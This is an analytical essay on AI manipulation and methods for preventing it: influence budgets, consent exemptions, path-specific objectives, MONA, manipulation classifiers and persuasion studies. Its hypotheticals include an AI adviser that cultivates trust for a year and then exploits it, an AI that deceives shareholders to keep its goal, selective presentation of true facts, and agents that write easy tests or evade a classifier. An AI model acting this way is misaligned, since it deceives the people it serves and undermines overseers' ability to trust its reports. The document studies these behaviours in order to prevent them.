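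Suppose most straightforward courses would shift a student's outlook by about 4 points on some scale. A course that shifted it by 12 would be unusual, and so would one that avoided every persuasive argument to keep the shift at zero. Harms's similarity factor scores a shift of zero best, which biases it against teaching, and the suggestion removes that bias. The reader also wanted the AI to ask the person whenever it suspected it was about to influence them more or less than they intended.

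Harms thought something like this might work but worried about the details. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to AIs that brainwash their users into holding certain values. An AI with a budget of 4 points could use all of it to help the propagandist, for instance by choosing readings that favour his party. The student's outlook would shift by an ordinary amount, but in the direction the propagandist rewards. Harms said the AI would have to use its budget in a more typical way, though he still found the idea of approved influence promising.

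The reader agreed that it was not enough for the amount of influence to be unsurprising for the task, and proposed that the way the AI exerts it, and anything else about it that could vary, should be unsurprising too. This would exclude the propagandist's reading list, but it brings the proposal close to a rule about permitted means of persuasion, and designers would have to decide which features of a lesson to compare.

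They would also have to decide what counts as ordinary. If they used existing AI tutors as the standard, and those tutors already encouraged reliance, the budget would allow some reliance. Small permitted amounts could also add up, as in the earlier example of slow cultivation. A limit on the running total would prevent this, but it would also cut off an enthusiastic student who kept asking for more philosophy.

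The reader was not sure that an AI should always turn down an offer like the propagandist's. For example, an insurance company might pay someone to quit smoking, and the person might welcome both the money and the change. The AI could describe the offer, with its benefits and harms, and let the person decide.

### Exempting what the person asked for

Consent might therefore work better than a fixed budget. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss a more cautious view that counts all intentional influence as manipulation. On that view, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would be manipulating their beliefs, and it would be useless if it stopped influencing them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think people can meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to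 learn more mathematics. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but does not agree.

A penalty could exempt changes that a person knowingly asked for. This would cover the lesson on compound interest but not the reserve, because the person asked questions about money and never asked to become less inclined to think about it alone. Unlike the exemption for messages, this one treats the two cases differently even though both consist of answers.

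To exempt an answer or a requested lesson, the system would have to establish what the person had agreed to and how well they understood it. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people may not know how a system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and it is unclear which of these matter for consent. Asking people is unreliable because they may be mistaken about the system, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can itself prompt them to say yes.

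It can also be hard to tell a request from a wish. Harms asks whether an AI should act on something he has written in his diary, which is strong evidence of what he wants but not an instruction. He also imagines Alice, whose blog says that ice cream cheers her up. She is sad, and sends her AI to buy other groceries. The AI has money left over and believes she would want ice cream. Harms leaves open what it should do.

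A wrong guess about ice cream does little harm. But if a system could treat any evidence of a wish as permission to change someone's mind, what was exempt would depend on the system's own predictions. Harms would let a corrigible system follow an explicit command to give someone certain values in the future, but he doesn't think it should pursue those values on its own initiative. An exemption for consent would be safer if it also applied only to explicit requests.

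The restriction discourages unrequested warnings. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a message accepting an offer on a used car, and the AI notices signs of fraud. The AI would incur a penalty for warning the person, because that would change a belief they hadn't asked it to change, but no penalty for staying silent. Asking for permission hardly helps, because "Would you like to hear about a problem with this seller?" already conveys most of the warning.

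People could give advance permission for warnings. The proposal for influence budgets similarly allows steps that plainly protect a person's safety or their ability to communicate. But a system that was building a reserve could use this permission to issue frequent, exaggerated warnings until the person was afraid to decide anything without the system. Designers could limit the exemption to dangers that someone else can verify, but this would discourage some true warnings.

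### Agreeing to an unknown conclusion

Someone who asks for a lesson usually does not know what they will believe afterward. If the tutor described the new belief in enough detail for the person to agree to it, the tutor would already have taught it. So the person can agree beforehand only to a subject or a method, and the exemption has to cover whatever they conclude.

This matters more for moral philosophy than for compound interest, where anyone can check the answer. In an example from an online discussion of corrigibility, an AI offers to set out the most important arguments for and against a view so that the user can decide whether to change their mind. The AI is honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to make them easy to understand also make them very convincing. The user could ask many questions, get honest answers to all of them, agree with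 every step, and still end up convinced of something false.

Designers could also ask people what they think of the result. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask about meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, Facebook could ask users how much time they would want to spend on it next month, and its recommender system could take the answer into account. Carroll and colleagues add that a platform could ask people afterwards whether they approve of a change in their preferences.

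An exemption might require that the person agree to the change both before and after it happens. The table shows how this rule applies to the lesson and to three cases from the earlier discussion of people whose values change.

| Change | Agrees beforehand | Approves afterwards | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about compound interest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Derek becomes a poet and hates it | Yes | No | No |
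| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | No |
| A teenager comes to love piano lessons | No | Yes | No |

This rule is more permissive than ParetoUD, under which every version of the person that the system could bring about can object to a policy. This rule counts only the views of the person before the lesson and after it. It still treats the piano lessons like the conspiracy theories. It also depends on an answer given after the lesson, so either the system would have to predict that answer or designers would have to delay part of the system's reward.

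Meta-preferences could help especially with the reserve. A system could ask someone at the start how well they want to be able to manage without it in a year. If they say they want to manage their own budget, designers have a reason to penalize growing reliance but not growing understanding, and they don't need a general theory of human values to justify it. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a platform's interests may conflict with what its users want for themselves, and that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical. A company that earns money from each conversation has little reason to ask this question. Harms's example of wanting to want exercise also shows that a meta-preference is not the same as permission.

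### Consent that the system has cultivated

After relying on the system for a year, the person in the reserve case might explicitly and sincerely ask it where to put their savings. If consent exempts whatever follows, the recommendation in month 18 carries no penalty, and a loyal person might well approve of it afterwards.

*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* describes such a system, which always does what its user tells it to do but influences what the user tells it to do. The essay argues that recommendation algorithms already do something similar in a primitive form, since they follow preferences they help shape. The comparison is useful, but it is not evidence that existing systems build reserves, because a recommender can shape preferences without planning to exploit them later.

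One response is to count only consent that the person gave before the system had much influence over them. If they said in the first week that they wanted to keep checking the system's advice, a later request to stop checking would not be exempt. But this would hold people to choices they made when they knew less. Someone who has spent a year learning about investing may have good reasons to delegate some of it, and a student who first wanted only arithmetic may now want philosophy.

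Designers could instead penalize the system for changing which requests a person makes, while exempting the effects of granting them. Suppose the system cultivates a person for a year, and this raises from 10% to 70% the chance that they ask it to choose their investments. The penalty would be based on the difference of 0.6. But a good lesson on compound interest might raise from 5% to 65% the chance that they ask for a lesson on bonds, also a difference of 0.6. The equal-charge argument therefore applies to requests too. To separate the two cases, designers would have to decide which requests reflect the person's own judgement.

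*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is pessimistic about whether anyone can make this distinction precise. It argues that people think about manipulation incoherently because they rely on unscientific intuitions about free will. It then reviews every method its author could think of for getting future AI systems to talk to people without trying to manipulate their desires, and concludes that none helps much with the technical problem the author is working on. This pessimism seems excessive when a newcomer asks how compound interest works, since the system has had no chance to shape the request. It is harder to dismiss when the person has taken the system's advice every day for a year, because that advice may have shaped what they ask for.

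## Can training remove the motive to change beliefs instead of charging for the change?

Tests, influence budgets and consent are all ways to separate good influence from bad while the system still has a reason to exert both. Designers could instead try to remove that reason. In the reserve case, the system spends a year winning someone's trust because it will benefit from that trust in month 18. If developers trained it on a reward that excluded anything it gained through that trust, the year of preparation would not increase its reward, and they would not need to penalize changes in belief.

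The equal-charge argument doesn't apply to this approach, because a lesson and a reserve with the same measured effects can still differ in how those effects contribute to the system's reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general method for removing an agent's motive to change chosen variables. A path-specific objective is a training objective that ignores reward gained through those variables. The agent is not penalized for changing them, but it gains no reward by doing so.

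### Tracing the routes from action to reward

The method starts from a causal influence diagram, which has separate kinds of node for the agent's actions, its rewards and everything else. An arrow runs from each node to the nodes it directly affects. Suppose a tutoring system's reward is its pupil's test score. One route runs from the lesson to the pupil's understanding, and then to the score. Another runs from the lesson to the pupil's trust in the tutor, then to how many exercises the pupil is willing to do, and then to the score.

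*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, introduced the concept of a control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can gain reward by changing that variable. A diagram allows this incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from the action, through the variable, to a reward. The tutor's diagram has such a chain through trust, so the tutor may have an incentive to raise the pupil's trust even though its reward formula contains only the test score.

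Designers then divide the state of the world into a delicate part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, and a robust part, which is everything else. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a person's political beliefs as an example of delicate state. There may be no defensible ranking of such beliefs, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. A reward for raising a share price would be easy to write, but raising it deliberately may be market manipulation.

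By this definition, a pupil's understanding of compound interest need not be delicate, because anyone can mark the pupil's answers. The pupil's trust in the tutor is more likely to be delicate, because the right amount of trust depends on how good the tutor is, and the tutor can use flattery to gain more.

### Rewarding the agent as if trust had not responded

With the diagram drawn and divided, designers compute the agent's reward in three steps.

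1. Choose a default action, such as giving no lesson, and estimate how the delicate state would develop after it.
2. For each action the agent might take, simulate what happens to the robust state while the delicate state follows its default course.
3. Work out the reward in that simulated world, and train the agent to maximize it.

If $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar{a}$ the default action and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ the course of the delicate state after the default action, the objective is

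$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}).$$

Ordinary training uses $U(a, Z_a)$, in which the delicate state responds to what the agent does. Step 2 deletes the diagram's arrows into the delicate state from the agent's current and later actions and from the robust state. It removes the arrows from the robust state because the tutor could also raise trust indirectly, for instance through the pupil's good marks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if no chain of arrows leads from the action to trust, the agent has no control incentive over trust. The pupil's actual trust may still change, because the arrows are deleted only in the calculation.

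They suggest three ways to estimate the default course.

| Estimate | What designers do | For a pupil's trust in a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Choose a policy they consider trustworthy and simulate the delicate state under it | Simulate a term with a plain, unflattering tutor |
| State baseline | Write a rule for how the delicate state usually develops | Assume that trust rises slightly each month |
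| Fixed state | Assume that the delicate state stays the same | Assume that trust stays at this week's level |

The policy baseline is the most principled, but it needs a simulation of the whole system. A fixed state needs only a record of the present, and it works if designers expect little change. Whichever they choose, even a poor estimate leaves the agent with no incentive to change the delicate state, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. Errors matter more with an impact penalty, because an error in its baseline changes the penalty for each action.

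Step 2 is harder. To find out what a flattering lesson would have achieved without the extra trust, designers would need a pupil who had heard the flattery but trusted the tutor no more than before, and no such pupil exists. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, for effects lasting more than one step, designers cannot learn this from experiments alone, although they can from a simulation. But to simulate real pupils, they would need much the same data about how people change as they would need to penalize unnatural shifts in preference.

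### The ice-cream task

In the paper's simplest experiment, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so long that the reward is only 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate.

An agent with the standard objective pushes the person out of the way, takes the short path and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the simulation keeps the person where they were, so pushing them doesn't clear the short path, and taking it earns nothing. This agent takes the long path and earns 1.

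The designers want the lower figure, because the training reward counts ice cream but not the effect on the person. Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents with a fuller reward, which neither had trained on, that subtracts 11 for barging. The standard agent's total drops to −1, while the other agent's stays at 1. In a world this small, the designers could have put the 11 points into the reward, but the method is for cases in which nobody knows what to subtract.

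In a further test, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. If it knocked the person into the river by accident, it then took the short path, because the calculation at each step starts from where the person is now. Its expected reward rose to 1.43, and its expected score on the fuller reward was 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, since the agent adapts to changes it had no motive to cause.

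This approach is less desirable for the reserve. In an earlier example, a year of encouraged reliance raised the chance that someone would follow a bad recommendation from 30% to 80%. A path-specific objective that treats reliance as delicate gives a system no reason to encourage that reliance. But the person might come to rely on the system anyway because its answers were good. If the calculation in month 18 starts from the person as they are then, the system can expect its recommendation to succeed 80% of the time, so it has a reason to make it. The stepwise baseline had the same weakness. Designers could hold reliance at its first-week level, so that the system always plans as if the chance were 30%. That would make the bad recommendation less attractive but wouldn't rule it out.

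### A simulated recommender

The second experiment uses a simulation of content recommendation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network picks an article for each user it meets and earns 1 point for a click. Users who click turn up more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown.

Each network learns from its own clicks, and every ten steps copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. Under this selection, recommenders gradually attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and changed the score that decides which networks survive, so that it counted the clicks a network would have received if users' preferences had followed one of three default courses. In the policy baseline, preferences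 changed as they would under random recommendations. In the state baseline, each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and in the fixed state, everyone kept their initial preferences.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. In this setting, removing the motive left accuracy about the same and made training take less than 15% longer.

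It did not stop the drift, however. Even a recommender that chose at random and never learned shifted preferences, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they are shown. An accurate recommender shifts preferences faster because it keeps showing each user the same favourite topic. The same pattern appeared with an older remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that they benefit less from changes they have caused. At first it slowed both learning and drift, but later it made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

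### When are unmotivated side effects harmless?

Removing the incentive is enough only if unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable when this is true. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives rough handling. The recommender's users were not stable in this sense. It is hard to show that a state is stable, though one bad example is enough to show that it isn't. Stability may also be a matter of degree.

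Farquhar and colleagues suppose that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are pulled in many directions by different influences. This is plausible for someone taking their first lesson from an AI tutor. But over a year, that person might come to take most of their advice from one system and stop checking it. They would then no longer be exposed to many influences, so the assumption would be less plausible and could be false.

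An AI with no incentive to change beliefs can still change them systematically as a side effect. If the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them, a recommender that looks only for interesting content will radicalize them. Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* describes this problem, which arises whenever the delicate state (here, the user's beliefs) and the reward carry information about each other. The AI can then act much as if it were manipulating people on purpose. Advice about money could work this way. If people prefer complete answers to hints, a system that tries only to give today's best answer will leave them with less and less practice at working things out, even if none of its reward comes from their dependence.

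### What would a tutor lose?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tutor's reward is its pupil's score on a test out of ten, and that the tutor has three options. The pupil scores 4 with no lesson and 8 after an honest lesson. A flattering lesson explains the subject less well, but it makes the pupil trust the tutor more, so the pupil does more of the exercises the tutor sets. The pupil then scores 9, and 2 of those points come from the added trust.

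The table shows the reward for each option when the default action is to give no lesson.

| What counts as delicate | No lesson | Honest lesson | Flattering lesson | What the tutor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 4 | 8 | 9 | Flatters |
| Only trust in the tutor | 4 | 8 | 7 | Teaches honestly |
| All of the pupil's beliefs | 4 | 4 | 4 | Has no reason to prefer any option |

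When only trust is delicate, the honest lesson keeps its full reward no matter how it affects the pupil's understanding or how long the effect lasts. The designer doesn't have to tune $\mu$ or choose a separate penalty horizon.

When all beliefs are delicate, the simulated pupil takes the test knowing only what they would have known without a lesson. Unlike a penalty, this doesn't discourage the tutor from teaching, but it gives the tutor no reason to teach either. If the reward also included a small bonus for finishing early, the tutor would say nothing. A better baseline, such as an honest tutor, would not help, because every option, including silence, would then score 8.

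Designers could avoid this by rewarding the tutor for the lesson itself, for example by asking an independent teacher to grade the text. That reward does not depend on changing the pupil's beliefs, so it remains even if all of those beliefs are delicate. But a grade for the text is a poor measure of whether this pupil learned anything, and the tutor could gain by misleading the grader.

Even the middle row of the table depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that none of the honest lesson's 8 points come through trust. Good teachers usually earn some trust, which makes pupils work harder. If more than 1 of those points came through trust, the honest lesson would score below 7, and the tutor would go back to flattery. The second assumption is that flattery comes with a worse explanation. If only half a point of the flattering lesson's 9 came through trust, it would still score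 8.5 and beat the honest lesson. The pupil's trust would then rise as a side effect, and designers would have to hope that this was harmless.

This approach hinders a philosophy lesson less than Harms's similarity factor does. Designers who treat the student's moral conclusions as delicate can still reward the tutor for how well the student restates an argument or spots a fallacy. The student may well change their mind along the way, and the reward doesn't penalize the tutor for that. Nor does it favor either side, which is arguably what people want from a philosophy teacher.

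More help is lost when the help depends on changing a delicate belief. For example, a health adviser might be rewarded for a patient's recovery, and the patient might take an effective medicine only if they come to trust their doctor. If trust in doctors is delicate, the adviser gains nothing by honestly answering the patient's doubts, because in the simulation the patient still refuses the medicine.

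So a great deal depends on what designers classify as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender experiment, they classified users' loyalty as robust, assuming it is wrong to try to change people's preferences but fair to win their loyalty with good service. As they intended, loyalty grew at about the same rate with the path-specific objective as without it. Loyalty in their simulation means only that a user comes back, which is much weaker than following advice without checking it. But an influence reserve also consists of loyalty, so an adviser trained with the same division would keep its whole incentive to build one.

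Classifying loyalty as delicate would remove that incentive and also an honest reason to serve people well. A recommender would still earn a point for a click today, but it would earn nothing when a user returns next month because today's article was good.

### Can designers separate trust from knowledge?

People's beliefs can also matter to a system because they determine its goal. Suppose shareholders tell an AI to run their company for profit, but would also ask for lower emissions if they learned how much the company pollutes. If the AI plans to maximize profit and foresees the new instruction, it has an incentive to give them false figures or convince them that global warming isn't real. Either would be belief tampering, which means changing, in ways nobody intended, the beliefs of people whose feedback shapes the system.

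One defence is to have the AI plan as if its present goal would never change. It then gains nothing by keeping the shareholders ignorant, but it may behave erratically when they give it a new goal, because it never planned for one.

A path-specific objective could also prevent belief tampering in principle. One critic doubts that it would work for most beliefs, because designers must split a person's beliefs into a safe part and a delicate part. In the simulated recommender, preferences and loyalty are separate lists of numbers, but a person's beliefs are much more tightly connected. A pupil might work through a compound-interest sum, see that the tutor was right, and trust the tutor more as a result. To simulate this pupil with the new understanding but the old trust, designers have to imagine someone who saw that the tutor was right and concluded nothing about the tutor from it.

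The objection is serious, though the split need not be perfect. In the tutor example, the flattering lesson gets 2 of its points through trust. If the simulation attributed only 1.5 points to trust, the flattering lesson would score 7.5 and the honest one would still score higher. If it attributed fewer than 1, the flattering lesson would score higher. A model of pupils might make this split accurately enough for arithmetic, where exercises and test scores leave a record. For advice about whether to leave a job, it is hard even to define the two parts.

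The same critic suggests two ways to do without the split. One is never to train a system on feedback from people it has already influenced. Pupils would rate a tutor at the end of a course, and developers would use the ratings only to train a new tutor from scratch, so the old tutor would not be rewarded for winning pupils over. Anthropic has trained chatbots in a similar way, with a fresh model for each round of feedback, though for reasons unrelated to belief tampering. The approach rules out training methods in which a person and a system go back and forth during a task. The new tutor could also learn to flatter, because pupils who enjoyed the old tutor's flattery may rate it highly.

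The other suggestion is to warn people in advance. A separate model would summarize how an argument is meant to change the reader's beliefs, and the reader would decide from the summary whether to read on. This assumes that hearing about a change of belief affects people less than the argument itself does. That seems right for propaganda, since someone can watch a friend's politics become more extreme without following them. It is wrong for a lesson on compound interest, because an accurate summary already contains most of the lesson, but that does no harm. The method would also take more time, since people would have roughly twice as much to evaluate. And it would do little against a reserve built from hundreds of helpful answers, each meant to change no more than a belief about money. The critic had not yet tested either suggestion.

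### Planning only one step ahead

Designers can also shorten the agent's planning horizon instead of penalizing changes to beliefs. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, which can include an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent then has no incentive to control any later state or reward, so an adviser would gain nothing in the first week by building trust to use in month 18. Nobody has to detect the plan or decide which beliefs are delicate. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to set itself easy tests, while the model trained one step at a time wrote programs that did better on a separate set of tests. The method doesn't prevent flattery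 that earns reward within a single step, because the agent still gains by impressing the overseer immediately. It also doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't acquired long-term aims in some other way.

Training on approval discourages lessons whose purpose the overseer cannot see in advance. A tutor could still learn to teach logarithms this week so that the pupil can work out doubling times next week, because an overseer who knows the subject would approve of the first stage. It would not learn to set an exercise that looks pointless to every teacher but makes the following month's material easy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compare such steps to a famous AlphaGo move that experts at first took for a blunder. The approval also has to be good enough for the agent to learn the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with a trained classifier's predictions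 in a small gridworld where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence about either safety or performance, because the training runs were very short and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to avoid the loss of performance by rewarding each step according to its predicted long-run value, as part of a design to stop agents resisting changes to their goals. A tutor trained this way could again learn to prepare lessons months ahead. It could also learn to cultivate trust, because its actions today have a higher predicted value if the pupil will follow its advice in month 18.

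## Can the penalty separate influence by its content or its means?

If designers cannot be sure of removing a system's motive to build a reserve, they could return to a penalty but apply it only to the kinds of influence they object to. This drops the equal-charge argument's premise that good and bad changes count alike. Designers could penalize changes in people's values but not in their beliefs, or penalize only false beliefs. They could also penalize methods such as exploiting someone's weaknesses, while exempting evidence and argument, regardless of what the person ends up thinking.

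### Exempting beliefs

An exemption for beliefs would usually spare the lesson on compound interest, as Harms's similarity factor does, but it would not always spare the teaching of true facts. Suppose an AI accurately explains to Anna and Ben, who both love pork, how intelligent pigs are. Anna already objected to killing intelligent animals but hadn't known that pigs were among them, so she gives up pork. Only her beliefs have changed. Ben had no such objection, but he comes to care about pigs for their own sake. The penalty applies in his case because his values have changed, even though he heard the same accurate explanation and may be glad he did.

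Someone has to decide which of these changes took place, and Ben himself may not know. Carroll and colleagues add in their 2023 paper on manipulation that the AI may not model people as having separate beliefs and preferences. Its plans might then not look like attempts to influence anyone's mind, even if they have that effect.

The exemption also shares the similarity factor's blindness to a reserve made only of beliefs about the AI's reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a recommendation takes time that a person values at 50 yuan, and that following a bad one would cost them 1,000 yuan. Checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a bad recommendation is above 5%. The person starts with no idea how reliable the system is and learns by the rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a track record. If $f$ of the first $n$ recommendations were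 bad, then

$$P(\text{next one is bad}) = \frac{f+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten good recommendations, the chance is 1/12, or about 8%, and the person keeps checking. After nineteen, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and they stop checking. Their values have not changed, so the penalty is zero throughout for any $\mu$.

### Penalizing only false beliefs

This person is right to believe that the system's advice has been good so far. If they also believe that the system isn't planning to mislead them, that belief is false from the beginning, but only someone who knew the plan could mark it as false. Designers who knew the plan wouldn't need a penalty to reveal it.

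A system can also build a reserve faster by choosing which truths to mention. Suppose it also made four recommendations that the person turned down and that would have lost money. The full record is then four bad recommendations out of 23, so the formula gives 5/25, or 20%, and checking is clearly worthwhile. If the system often mentions its 19 successes and never the four failures, the person stops checking, even though everything the system says is true. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real plane crashes.

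A penalty on false statements would miss both cases. A penalty on false beliefs could apply, since the person puts the risk at 4.8% when the full record suggests 20%, but designers would have to decide what belongs in the full record. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists cherry-picking as one way an AI can distort people's choices. Teachers also select facts. A first lesson on compound interest normally leaves out tax, inflation and bank charges, so a pupil may expect too much from a savings account. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives selective presentation of facts as its example of a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

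Someone also has to decide what is true. Jones and Bergen observe that the accepted answers to many questions have changed over time or are still disputed around the world, and that researchers' ideas of truth probably reflect their biases. If designers let a panel of experts decide, the penalty will discourage the AI from teaching anything the panel hasn't yet accepted, even if it is true. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so a panel of them would have had an AI penalized for correctly telling patients that bacteria can cause ulcers. On moral and political questions, no panel would satisfy everyone. If designers exempted disputed subjects, the AI could persuade people of anything there without penalty. If they penalized every change of mind on those subjects, the penalty would again discourage philosophy lessons.

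### Does persuasion depend on falsehood?

A penalty on falsehood could still be useful if AI systems needed false claims to persuade people. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the persuaders' claims from 0 to 100. On a subset of the claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It gave 81% of all the rated claims a score above 50, which Hackenburg and colleagues counted as accurate.

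The most persuasive models and prompts were often the least accurate. An instruction to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training open-source models by using a second model to select the replies most likely to persuade also made them 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

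However, the falsehoods may have been a by-product. Models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and persuasiveness was not positively associated with the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. That test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

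Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
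| Accurate claims per conversation (approximate, from the rows above) | 4.7 | 15.5 |

With its false claims removed, the most persuasive combination would still present about three times as many accurate claims as the average one. A penalty on falsehood would therefore probably make AI persuasion more accurate without making it much weaker. That would be useful, but it would do little about a reserve. The rating model also scored claims one at a time, so a system could pass with 22 true claims for one side and none for the other.

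### Penalizing the means

If a true belief can be part of a reserve, designers might look at how the system produced it. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as influence that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves.

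El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish outcome harm, which results from what the person is persuaded to do, from process harm, which results from the method of persuasion. If an AI used sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person then developed an eating disorder, there would be outcome harm but no process harm. An AI that frightened the same person into a sensible diet would cause process harm even if their health improved. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person and their circumstances. For example, advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

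The main attraction of this approach for an impact penalty is that designers could apply it when the system sends a message, without forecasting what the person will do in month 18. A lesson would receive the same penalty whether the pupil remembered it for a week or for life.

The division is less clear in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. They describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. Some techniques that bypass argument seem acceptable. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, from which a smoker may learn nothing new. Some features of good teaching can also make manipulation easier. El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness, praise and shared interests among the things that help an AI win trust, and they point out that trust makes people more receptive to both sound arguments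 and manipulation. They rate the risk of harm from building trust as intermediate, below deception and above personalization. A penalty on every technique in their list would apply to a friendly tutor who praised a pupil's work.

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of four features, and different definitions use different combinations of them. The table applies each feature to the lesson and the reserve.

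| Feature | What designers would have to establish | The lesson | The reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Whether influencing the person raises the system's training reward | Yes, if the reward is the pupil's test score | Yes, if the reward depends on whether the person follows later advice |
| Intent | Whether the system plans how its influence will serve its objective | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Whether the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | No | Yes |
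| Harm | Whether the influence leaves the person worse off | No | Not until month 18 |

Incentive and intent do not separate teaching from manipulation, because a good tutor also plans to change the pupil's beliefs and has an incentive to succeed. Intent would still help exclude accidents, such as a manipulative message that a system produces while trying actions at random. But existing definitions of intent generally require knowing the system's objective and its model of the world, which are hard to identify in language models.

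Using harm as the test would distinguish the cases too late. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. For the first 17 months, the person in the reserve case gets good advice and is better off for it. To count the harm earlier, designers would have to treat the loss of independence as bad in itself or forecast the month-18 recommendation.

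That leaves covertness, which is present from the start. The person knows that the system is giving them financial advice but not that it is building trust to use later. An outsider who read the messages might not know either, since they contain only good recommendations and sound reasons. The system's plan is what distinguishes this from ordinary advice, so designers would need some way to discover it, as they would to tell whether a person has a false belief about the system's intentions.

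### What a classifier could do

A penalty on means would need a classifier, a program that reads each message and flags manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest instructing a language model to do this or training one on examples. They cite a result that about 80 labelled examples were enough to train an accurate safety classifier, but warn that classifiers working from few or no examples are easy to exploit.

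Even with an imperfect classifier, penalizing only flagged messages could penalize teaching much less than penalizing every change does. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of manipulative messages and 2% of honest lessons, and the system loses $m$ points per flag. To deter a manipulative message worth $g$ points to the system, designers need $0.9m > g$, so $m$ must be above about $1.11g$. The expected penalty for an honest lesson is then about $0.02 \times 1.11g$, or $0.022g$. In the 24-month example, the lesson needed a reward of more than $1.84g$, over 80 times as much.

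The classifier would not discourage the system from building a reserve through nineteen good recommendations, because it would flag them no more often than honest advice and the system would earn its ordinary reward for each. But it might still prevent the reserve from being useful. If using it in month 18 required a message that lied to the person or frightened them, the classifier would probably flag that message, and the expected penalty would exceed the gain.

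A system with a large reserve of trust has less need to lie. It would have to talk a stranger into a bad investment, but someone who has stopped checking its advice may need only the name of a fund. The classifier would receive a short recommendation like the nineteen before it. The system would deceive the person by omitting its own interest in the fund, but the classifier could detect this only if it had information about that interest.

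### The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written

AI developers already distinguish good influence from bad in the instructions they write for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, combines a rule about content with a rule about means. Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis". That would cover the system that mentions only its successes. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not with bribery or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

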